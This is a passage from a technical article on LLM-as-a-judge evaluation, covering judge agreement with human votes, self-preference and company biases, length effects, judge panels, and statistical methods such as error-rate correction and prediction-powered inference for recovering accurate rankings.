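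Unlike in Gao and colleagues' study, the judges that agreed best with single votes also ranked the systems best. Five judges are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a very low kappa is a warning that a judge may rank systems poorly. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little, which may explain Luna's poor results.

### Checking one judge with another

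A developer without human votes may repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges, one from each company. On average, 80% of a single judge's significant results matched the voters' results, as did 90% of the results on which two judges agreed.

All of that gain came from Luna. Luna reached a significant result on 14 pairs and was wrong on half of them. When Han and Kim also required Haiku or Flash-Lite to agree, 7 of 8 results were right, so the second judge filtered out most of the errors. But this left no conclusion on the other 15 of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so neither improved on the other.

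Frequent disagreement between two judges is a warning that at least one is unreliable. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are reliable, since Haiku and Flash-Lite also agreed on the pair they both got wrong. Someone who ran all three judges would see that Luna disagreed with the other two, but would need human votes to establish that the mistakes were Luna's. A majority vote of all five judges didn't solve the problem either, since its tau of 0.778 was lower than that of Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

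### How many verdicts a judge needs

To find out how many battles each judge needs for a stable result, Han and Kim drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles from each pair of systems. They counted a pair as settled at the smallest sample size where at least 95% of the samples favoured the same system as the full set of human votes.

After 25 battles, human votes had settled 15 of the 23 pairs. Another seven took 50 battles, and the last took 100. Haiku and Flash-Lite each settled 22 pairs with 25 battles, even though the test favours the human votes, which also define the right answer.

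More battles did little to help the other judges. Opus settled 14 pairs with 25 battles and only one more with 50 or 100. On the remaining eight, its win rate was too close to 50% or on the wrong side of it. Luna failed to settle 16 pairs, or 70%. Choosing a different judge would have made far more difference than running the same one on more battles, at least up to the 100 per pair that Han and Kim could test.

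### Random errors or systematic ones

Random errors don't explain Haiku and Flash-Lite's results. On the eight pairs that took human voters 50 or more battles to settle, voters preferred the better system only about 60–66% of the time. Random errors at Haiku's accuracy would have lowered those win rates to about 53–55%, and settling the pairs would have taken hundreds of verdicts. Haiku settled at least seven of the eight with 25 verdicts each, which requires a win rate of about 65%. It must have preferred the better system at least as often as the voters did, as a judge that follows the majority would.

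The judges' shared disagreements with voters also support this conclusion. All three cheaper judges picked a side in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of these they all disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. With only one vote per battle, Han and Kim can't tell whether the judges share a bias or the voter was in the minority. But by a rough calculation, minority votes alone are enough to explain the shared disagreements if voters pick the majority preference a little over 70% of the time.

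Luna's errors need another explanation. A judge that guessed would reach a significant result in the wrong direction on about 2.5% of pairs, or fewer than one of the 23. Luna did so on seven pairs, and Opus and Sonnet on two each. Errors this one-sided must favour particular systems, and Han and Kim found that the judges preferred some companies' systems more than voters did. The data therefore best fit a judge that mostly follows the majority but also makes a systematic error. That error was small for Haiku and Flash-Lite, larger for Opus and Sonnet, and large enough to ruin Luna's ranking.

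This conclusion depends on the results for individual pairs, because a correlation over nine systems can't separate random errors from systematic ones. Nine systems are also too few to establish that Haiku is generally better at ranking than Opus.

The choice of systems makes the rankings even more fragile. Voters put three Claude models in the last three places, so how a judge scores Claude models affects a third of the ranking at once. If a judge moved all three to the top but otherwise kept the voters' order, it would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs. Its tau would be 0, the same as for a ranking unrelated to the voters', even though its only mistake was overrating one company's models.

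## Biases towards particular models and styles

Developers often pick the strongest model available as a judge, and that model, or a closely related one, is often among the systems they want to rank. If a judge favours its own answers, the resulting errors all help the same system, so running more comparisons won't cancel them out. A judge that favours long answers causes the same problem when some systems write longer answers than others.

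### Choosing its own answer

A judge that usually picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct. The judge's own answer is correct on 80 questions. It picks its own answer on 78 of those 80 and on 8 of the other 20, so it picks its own answer 86 times, and 78 of those picks are correct.

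Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias into credit that the judge wrongly gives its own answers and credit that it wrongly withholds:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × P(picks own answer when it is wrong) − accuracy × P(rejects own answer when it is right)

In the example this is 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.06, so the judge's errors raise its own win rate by 6 percentage points.

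To calculate this, researchers need to know which answer should have won. For open-ended requests, they can use human votes as the standard. On 30 September 2026, Arena published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. The judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. For example, if voters picked a model's responses in 40% of battles, a judge with that bias would pick them in 68%. A bias of that size would be much larger than the gap between most pairs of leading systems, although the analysis covered single verdicts and not rankings. Han and Kim report in their summary of the study that most of the judges also favoured responses from sibling models.

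A comparison with voters shows that a judge rates its own responses higher than voters do, but not that it does so because it wrote them. Other judges may overrate the same responses just as much.

### Preferences for a company's systems

Han and Kim's data allow that check because five judges from three companies evaluated the same systems. For each company, Han and Kim took the battles in which exactly one of the two systems was that company's. They then subtracted the company's win rate among voters from its win rate according to each judge. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with an added average over the five judges.

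| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
| Average | +4.1 | +6.8 | +2.7 | −12.2 | −12.0 |

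Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured their own company's systems, but judges from other companies often favoured those systems too. Luna, an OpenAI model, overrated Anthropic's systems more than twice as much as Anthropic's Opus did. Flash-Lite overrated Google's systems by 15.5 points, and Haiku, an Anthropic model, overrated them by 12.6, so most of Flash-Lite's apparent bias towards its own company could be a preference it shares with Haiku. Haiku underrated Anthropic's systems.

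These preferences were large enough to change the ranking. Voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. Each of these judges reversed six pairs, at least three of them by placing Claude Opus 4 above a system that voters preferred. Luna's preference for Anthropic's models distorted the ranking more, because voters had put all three Claude models at the bottom.

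The columns are not independent, because every extra win a judge gives Anthropic's systems is an extra loss for their opponents. Some of Luna's negative numbers are therefore a consequence of its one positive number. Mistral and Alibaba also had only one system each in the study, so their columns may reflect the judges' biases about those two models' writing rather than about the companies.

A common precaution is to leave out battles that involve the judge's own company. In this sample, that would have removed 31% to 63% of the battles, depending on the judge, and would not have addressed Luna's preference for Anthropic. A judge can also be related to another company's system if developers trained that system on the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favoured such "student" models, and that this bias was harder to detect than others. However, *Does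 a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models scoring stories favoured those from their own family only slightly.

### Accounting for quality with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used regression to separate favouritism from quality. Nine models answered 596 requests and then scored all the answers, as did human annotators. Leaving out some adjustments, the regression is

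judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a model from the same family wrote it)

δ accounts for how lenient or harsh the judge is in general, and β for how closely its scores follow the human ones. Suppose δ = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25. If people give two answers the same score of 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. Without the human scores, a judge whose own answers are poor could look fair, because its favouritism would offset their lower quality.

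GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their families. These effects were small, but so were the differences between the leading systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the self-preference, so the choice of judge could determine which came first.

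Noise in the human scores could explain part of this. Krippendorff's alpha among the three annotators per answer averaged only 0.28, partly because most answers got high scores. The regression doesn't fully adjust for quality when the measure of quality is noisy, so some of a strong model's real advantage ends up in its γ. Strong models would then appear to overrate their own answers, and weak models to underrate theirs. The results are close to this pattern, although GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with averages from judges in other families, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

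### When a judge prefers its own wrong answer

Questions with verifiable answers avoid the problem of noisy ratings. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. They also picked their own answers more often, usually correctly. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it picked its own.

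Yet when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen was seldom the one that got the problem wrong. Across the 11 models, those better at mathematics and general knowledge were also more likely to pick their own answers when those answers were wrong.

Even the 86% may not be favouritism. A model probably can't judge answers to a problem that it can't solve, and a judge that guessed at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with a different model's wrong answer, and measured how much less likely the judge was to pick the replacement. They counted only this difference as self-preference. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, they used answers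 that other language models had rated as inferior.

Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, this subtraction left only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed either no bias towards its own answers or a bias against them. GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 percentage points more likely to pick an inferior news summary if another model had written it than if it had written the summary itself.

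Some of the bigger models show larger effects than the average. In Roytburg and colleagues' rerun of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being better, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The mathematics result rests on only 20 problems, but the difference was also 19 points on general knowledge and 10 on programming. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on general knowledge but did not favour them on mathematics.

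The distinction matters for rankings because a judge that misses mistakes on hard questions mostly narrows the gaps between systems, while a judge that favours its own answers moves its own model up the ranking.

### Favouring and disfavouring oneself

Self-preference isn't universal even among recent models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, first scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own both times. As a baseline, each model also compared pairs of equally good answers by other models. The researchers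 treated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge picked it both times.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no meaningful bias either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Because the direction of the bias varies, it would be a mistake to mark down every judge's score for itself.

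The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so the baseline should be about half of the pairs on which the judge is consistent. This corrects for judges that often contradict themselves, but not for a judge that likes bullet points and also writes them. Such a judge would favour its own answers because of their formatting, regardless of who wrote them.

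GPT-5 and Gemini also determine which answers count as equal in quality. Three experts agreed with their judgments in 79.8% of cases in a deliberately difficult check, which is reasonable. Still, if the two models share a preference that Claude lacks, they will rate some of Claude's answers as equal to answers that Claude rates higher.

Judges may favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own texts from other authors'. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own texts better, self-preference rose roughly in proportion. If recognition is the cause, disguising the author should reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that replacing a few words with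 synonyms did reduce it, but self-preference returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers. Judges may also recognise, or simply prefer, the content of their own answers.

Changes to the judging procedure have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues reduced harmful self-preference by having judges reason at length before the verdict. But in Roytburg and colleagues' controlled tests, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning increased self-preference in some Qwen models. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

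### Length and formatting

Length is easier to study than authorship, because a program can measure it and a researcher can change it. The correction that Dubois and colleagues added to AlpacaEval in 2024, to offset its judge's taste for long answers, is a logistic regression. It predicts the chance that the judge prefers a system's answer to the baseline's:

log-odds of a win = system's advantage + φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the difference) + adjustment for the instruction

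The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's verdicts depend on length. Because tanh levels off for large values, a response that is ten times too long gets little more credit than one that is three times too long. The last term accounts for the fact that some instructions suit one system better than the other.

After fitting the regression, the developers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the system would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose a system's advantage is 0.2, φ is 0.6, the instruction makes no difference, and the system's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and removing it lowers the predicted win rate from 66% to 55%.

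Using a regression to control for answer length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is a little surprising because Arena's voters also tend to like longer answers, and the regression removes the whole effect of length, including the part of the judge's preference that voters share.

Removing a judge's preference that voters share can bring its judgments closer to theirs or move them further away. If the voters' length coefficient is 0.2 and the judge's is 0.6, removing the judge's preference reduces the difference from 0.4 to 0.2. If the judge's coefficient is only 0.3, the difference grows from 0.1 to 0.2. Removing the preference completely helps only if it is more than twice as strong in the judge as in the voters. The improvement in AlpacaEval's ranking suggests that its GPT-4 judge was well above that threshold.

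Other judges may not favor long answers more than people do. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores. People liked the longer answers about as much as the judges did, so removing the effect of length would have made these judges agree less with people. Maia Polo and colleagues argue more generally that a correction meant to improve agreement with people should remove only the difference between the judge and people. Estimating that difference requires some human votes, whereas AlpacaEval's length correction needs none.

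The right correction also depends on which human ranking the judge is supposed to match. Arena can apply a similar regression, called style control, to its votes, with terms for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The style-controlled leaderboard already removes the effect of voters' taste for these features, so if it is the reference, it makes sense to remove the effect of the judge's taste too. Comparing a corrected judge with uncorrected votes, or the reverse, mixes the judge's errors with a difference in what the two rankings measure.

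Experiments that rewrite answers show how sensitive judges are to presentation. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% when they changed the length. These numbers alone don't establish a bias relative to people, who might also change their minds after the same rewrites. Testing for that bias would require human votes on both the original and rewritten answers.

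### Why more judges may not help

If judges have different biases, combining several judges should even them out. Verga and colleagues proposed panels of different models for this reason in 2024, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using models from several families in a panel when no human ratings are available.

The benefit depends on the judges making different errors. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge. For cases in between, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth:

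n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ρ = 0.44, nine judges are worth only two.

In Han and Kim's table of company preferences, averaging across judges cancels much of the bias for some companies but not for others. The five judges' bias on Anthropic's systems ranged from −11 to +25 points but averaged about +4. All five underrated the Mistral and Alibaba systems, so the average is still 12 points too low for each. Adding a sixth judge with the same bias would barely change that average.

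This is probably one reason why the five judges' majority vote ranked the systems less well than Haiku or Flash-Lite did alone. Three of the five judges came from Anthropic, and two of those had similar preferences, so they counted almost as one judge with two votes. Drawing the judges from more companies would help with this, but not with preferences shared by models from every company. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge also did at least as well as the panel.

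Arena's analysis found that its twelve judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Han and Kim report that in the battles where all twelve picked the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. One might expect a higher rate, since unanimous verdicts would presumably fall mainly on easy battles, where voters would agree too.

Part of the mismatch must come from voters who disagreed with the majority. If a typical voter picked the majority preference 70% of the time in these battles, 60.6% agreement would mean that the unanimous verdict matched the majority preference in about 77% of them. If voters picked the majority preference only about 61% of the time, all the unanimous verdicts could have matched it. Either way, the judges' unanimous verdicts were poor predictors of what the person who asked the question would choose.

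A developer who wants a panel should therefore look for judges whose errors favour different systems. Models from different companies are a sensible starting point, but Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies and have nearly the same preferences, while Haiku and Opus come from the same company and disagree about that company's systems. The only way to identify such judges is to compare each one with human votes on the systems in question, and a developer who has those votes may find that the best single judge is good enough.

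## Correcting a judge with human votes

A developer who has some human votes on the systems being compared can use them to correct a judge's results as well as to choose a judge. Suppose a judge has decided 10,000 battles and people have voted on 200 of them. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the votes on those 200 shows how far the judge's average is from the voters', which is enough to correct a win rate or a ranking. It doesn't identify which of the other 9,800 verdicts are wrong.

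### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a judge prefers system X to system Y in 55% of battles. In the battles that people also voted on, the judge picks X 80% of the time when voters chose X, but picks Y only 65% of the time when voters chose Y. Medical statisticians call these two rates sensitivity and specificity. The judge misses a larger share of Y's wins than of X's, so 55% is probably too high an estimate of how often voters would prefer X.

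If θ is X's win rate among voters, the judge's observed rate is

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

corrected rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

X's corrected win rate is (0.55 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.20/0.45 = 0.44, so voters prefer Y, although the judge's raw verdicts favour X.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the two error rates. That uncertainty can have a large effect on the corrected rate because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.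 With J = 0.45, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 2.2-point error in the corrected rate.

Suppose the two error rates in the example come from 200 votes, 100 for each system. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 95% interval around 44% runs from about 31% to 58%. If the developer ignored the judge and counted 200 votes, the interval would be about 38% to 51%.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives the more precise answer. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the two systems are evenly matched, both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena battles was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

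The correction removed most of the bias. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models from 2023 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using a random 10% of the votes to measure the judge's error rates. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### When the error rates don't carry over

The main advantage of this method is that a developer might measure the error rates once and reuse them for every new system, without collecting more votes. The formula still works if the new system wins much more or less often than the old ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by using different shares of positive labels in the labelled data and the test data. The corrected estimates were off by less than 0.7 points on average, while the paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's scores directly, was off by as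 much as 14 points.

But reuse also requires the judge to make the same errors on the new system, and a judge that favours certain companies or styles won't. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates on Arena battles between Claude Opus 4 and three opponents. As a judge, GPT-4o mini recognised 74% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wins over Claude but only 44% of Qwen3-235B's. These figures are rough, since each comes from a few dozen battles at most, but a difference of that size would make a reused correction badly wrong. Voters preferred Claude to Qwen in 45% of battles. If these estimates were exact, GPT-4o mini would put Claude's win rate at 62%, and correcting this with the error rates from the Gemini battles would move it further from the voters' figure, to 84%.

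*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening on questions with known answers. Judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong, and the answer key replaced human votes. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
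| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

On biology, correcting both models with the same error rates turned Gemma's small lead into a large, apparently certain deficit. The judge's accuracy was close to chance on Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) but better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

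Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A clear difference means the systems shouldn't share error rates. Failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics, the difference in J was consistent with zero, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Measuring J separately also requires labels for each system, which removes much of the saving from reusing the error rates.

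A developer comparing two versions of the same product may have better reason to expect stable error rates. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If both rates are the same for the old and new versions, every measured difference is 0.85 times the real one. A real gain of 4 points is measured as 3.4, and dividing by 0.85 corrects it. But if both versions succeed half the time and the new one's failures are convincing enough to lower the judge's specificity on its answers to 0.90, the measured gain is 2.5 points even though the real gain is zero.

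### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating its error rates. Count each vote or verdict for X as 1 and each one for Y as 0. Then

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled battles + average of (vote − verdict) on labelled battles

Suppose the judge gives X 55% of the 9,800 battles without votes. On the 200 with votes, the judge gives X 57% and the voters give X 47%. The voters' figure is 10 points lower, so we subtract 10 points from the 55% and estimate 45%.

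The estimate is unbiased if the developer chose the labelled battles at random from the same pool as the rest. The judge's average error is then the same on both sets, apart from chance, and adding the difference cancels it. This works for any bias, including self-preference or a preference for long answers, even if the developer doesn't know the cause. If the judge always picks X, for example, the first term is 100% and the second is the voters' average minus 100%, so the estimate equals the voters' average.

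Whether the judge makes the estimate more precise is a separate matter. With N unlabelled and n labelled battles, the variance is

Var(verdict)/N + Var(vote − verdict)/n

Verdicts are easy to collect, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The interval is then narrower than one from the votes alone only if the difference between vote and verdict varies less than the votes do. For two evenly matched systems, the variance of a single vote is 0.25. If the judge's errors favour both systems equally, the variance of the difference equals its error rate. The judge must therefore match more than 75% of votes to narrow the interval, and one that matches 67% has an error rate of 0.33 and would widen it.

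A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average vote + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled battles − judge's average on labelled battles)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The best weight depends on the correlation ρ between votes and verdicts. With that weight and plenty of unlabelled battles, each vote is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) votes without the judge. For evenly matched systems and balanced errors, ρ is twice the accuracy minus one. At 67% accuracy, 200 votes are worth about 226, and at 85%, about 392.

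Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, even the untuned version of prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the error-rate correction. On each of their three Arena pairs, they used 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction, 35 to 44 with the untuned version, and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. Using the judges' raw verdicts was much worse than any of these methods. For GPT-4o mini on one pair and both judges on another, the intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

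A standard 90% interval from 41 to 49 votes alone is about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the tuned method's. The theoretical guarantee that the tuned method is never worse than the votes alone applies to large samples, and these judges were too weak to add much to so few votes.

Prediction-powered inference also needs representative votes for the system under test. If the votes cover only easy requests, the developer will measure the wrong average error. Even with representative votes, a single sample can be misleading. On Fiedler's biology questions, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true value.

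### From win rates to rankings

Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, extend the method to rankings. (Arena's AutoEval shares the name but uses a different method, a reward model trained on votes.) Fitting the Bradley–Terry model normally means minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the strengths predict the votes. Boyeau and colleagues replace it with a combination of three losses:

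loss on human votes − λ × loss on the judge's verdicts for the same battles + λ × loss on the judge's verdicts for unlabelled battles

As with a win rate, the two judge terms cancel on average, so the judge's biases don't shift the estimated strengths. The judge's many verdicts on comparisons without human votes can still reduce the noise.

Boyeau and colleagues tested this correction on 3,355 MT-Bench comparisons among six models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining 100 human votes with the judge's verdicts gave about the same precision as 120 to 125 human votes alone. The resulting rankings were also closer to the ranking from all the votes than those based on the same number of human votes alone.

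Ranking many systems leaves few human votes for each one. If 200 labelled battles cover 20 systems evenly, each system appears in only 20 battles, and its win rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The method can correct a judge's overall habits with so few votes, but it is unlikely to detect that the judge overrates one particular system by five points. It can't detect this at all for a new system that appears in none of the labelled battles.

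### The limit on saved labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that tuned prediction-powered inference has the lowest possible variance among unbiased methods that combine a random sample of true labels with any number of yes-or-no verdicts from a judge. The largest gain any of these methods can achieve is therefore the factor 1/(1 − ρ²).

Their main theorem limits ρ. Let b be the evaluated system's true score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and let a be the share of its answers that the judge assesses correctly. If 1/2 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 1/2. The factor is then at most 2, so a judge that is no more accurate than the system it evaluates can save at most half the labels.

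Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge gives the right verdict on 900 of the answers. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 errors are correct answers that it also flags. Half of its flags are then false. More verdicts would give a more precise estimate of how often the judge flags answers, but only true labels can show what share of the flags are false. In this best case, each true label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 labels used alone. If the judge instead flags 50 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, each label is worth only about 1.25.

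A judge with high agreement may not save even that many labels. One that approved every answer would be right 90% of the time here but save none.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor stayed below 2 for all six systems on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. On the MMLU exam, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above 2 for the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

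The theorem allows larger savings where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many errors as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The same limits apply to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

For preferences between two close systems, the theorem's condition usually fails, because each system wins about half its battles and the judge matches more than half the votes. But disagreement among voters sets a tighter limit. If voters pick the majority preference 70% of the time, a perfect judge, which always picks it, has a correlation of only 0.4 with single votes on an evenly matched pair. Each vote combined with that judge's verdicts is then worth 1.19 votes without them, a saving of about one vote in six.

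### Calibrated ratings without votes on the new system

To save more than this, a developer has to assume that something learned from votes on other systems also applies to the new one. Kargi and Salinas (2026) make this assumption in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* to estimate a new system's human rating without any votes on that system. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

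Kargi and Salinas used data on 55 models from Arena. Eight open-weight judges each assessed about 25,000 battles. They saw each pair of responses in both orders and marked both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as helpfulness and factuality. The difference between the two responses' average marks, s, shows how strongly the judge prefers one of them. Kargi and Salinas first turned each difference into a win, loss or tie and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, as most leaderboards do.

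The resulting rankings were good, with a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.98, but the distances between systems were wrong. Every judge tended to overrate strong systems and underrate weak ones, and the ratings were off by 45.9 points on average. Gera and colleagues called this pattern of exaggerating the gaps between systems "decisiveness".

The remedy is to replace the win or loss with a probability:

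P(first response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The program chooses β so that the probabilities fit human votes on battles between the other 54 models. With β = 0.5, a difference of half a mark gives the better response a 56% chance of winning, and a difference of four marks gives it 88%. The Bradley–Terry model then uses these probabilities as fractional wins, whereas previously each would have counted as one full win.

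This reduced the average error to 17.9 points, with individual judges ranging from 13.6 to 24.5. With an error of 17.9 points, two equal systems would have a predicted win rate of about 53% instead of 50%. The order of the systems hardly changed, since no judge's rank correlation moved by more than 0.012. Calibration therefore helps in estimating how far apart two systems are, but it doesn't help when a judge puts them in the wrong order.

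Kargi and Salinas then use conformal prediction to put an interval around each rating. The method bases the width of the interval on the errors that the judge made on systems with known human ratings:

1. For each of 27 such systems, divide the size of the rating error by the rating's standard error, which comes from resampling the system's battles.
2. Sort the 27 ratios. For a 90% interval, take the 26th smallest.
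3. Multiply this ratio by the new system's standard error, and extend the interval by that amount on either side of its rating.

If the chosen ratio is 3 and the new system's standard error is 12 points, the interval is the rating plus or minus 36. Across the eight judges, the typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, compared with 132 to 261 without calibrated probabilities. The intervals contained the human rating 92–96% of the time. Even a 74-point interval is too wide to separate close competitors, since a system rated 37 points above another would win 55% of their comparisons.

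The 90% guarantee is an average over new systems that resemble the old ones. It doesn't hold separately for each company's systems, so a judge could keep overrating models from its own family while overall coverage stayed at 90%. Coverage also fell below 90% when Kargi and Salinas reused the intervals on other data. Only 71% of the intervals contained the human rating on a newer set of Arena battles, and 82% did on votes from ComparIA, a French-language site. Recalculating the ratio with human ratings from the new data raised both figures to about 94%. The value of β transferred much better, and reusing it added less than one point to the average error on either dataset.

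Those transfer tests left out two Qwen judges that had already failed in French, where the gap between their marks for two responses barely predicted whether voters would agree with them. One of them, Qwen3-32B, reversed its choice in 46.8% of comparisons when the responses swapped places, and using its probabilities lowered its rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.58. A developer can check for such reversals before collecting any votes.

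### Training a judge on votes

With enough votes, a developer can train the judge itself to predict them. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often prefer such judges to prompted frontier models because they perform better despite being smaller and are more robust to common biases. The main worry is how long a judge trained on today's systems stays accurate.

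AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July 2026, applies this approach on a very large scale, with a reward model trained on millions of votes. Arena ranks a new system in four steps:

1. It samples real requests from the site, each with a pair of responses.
2. It replaces one response in each pair with the new system's answer to the same request.
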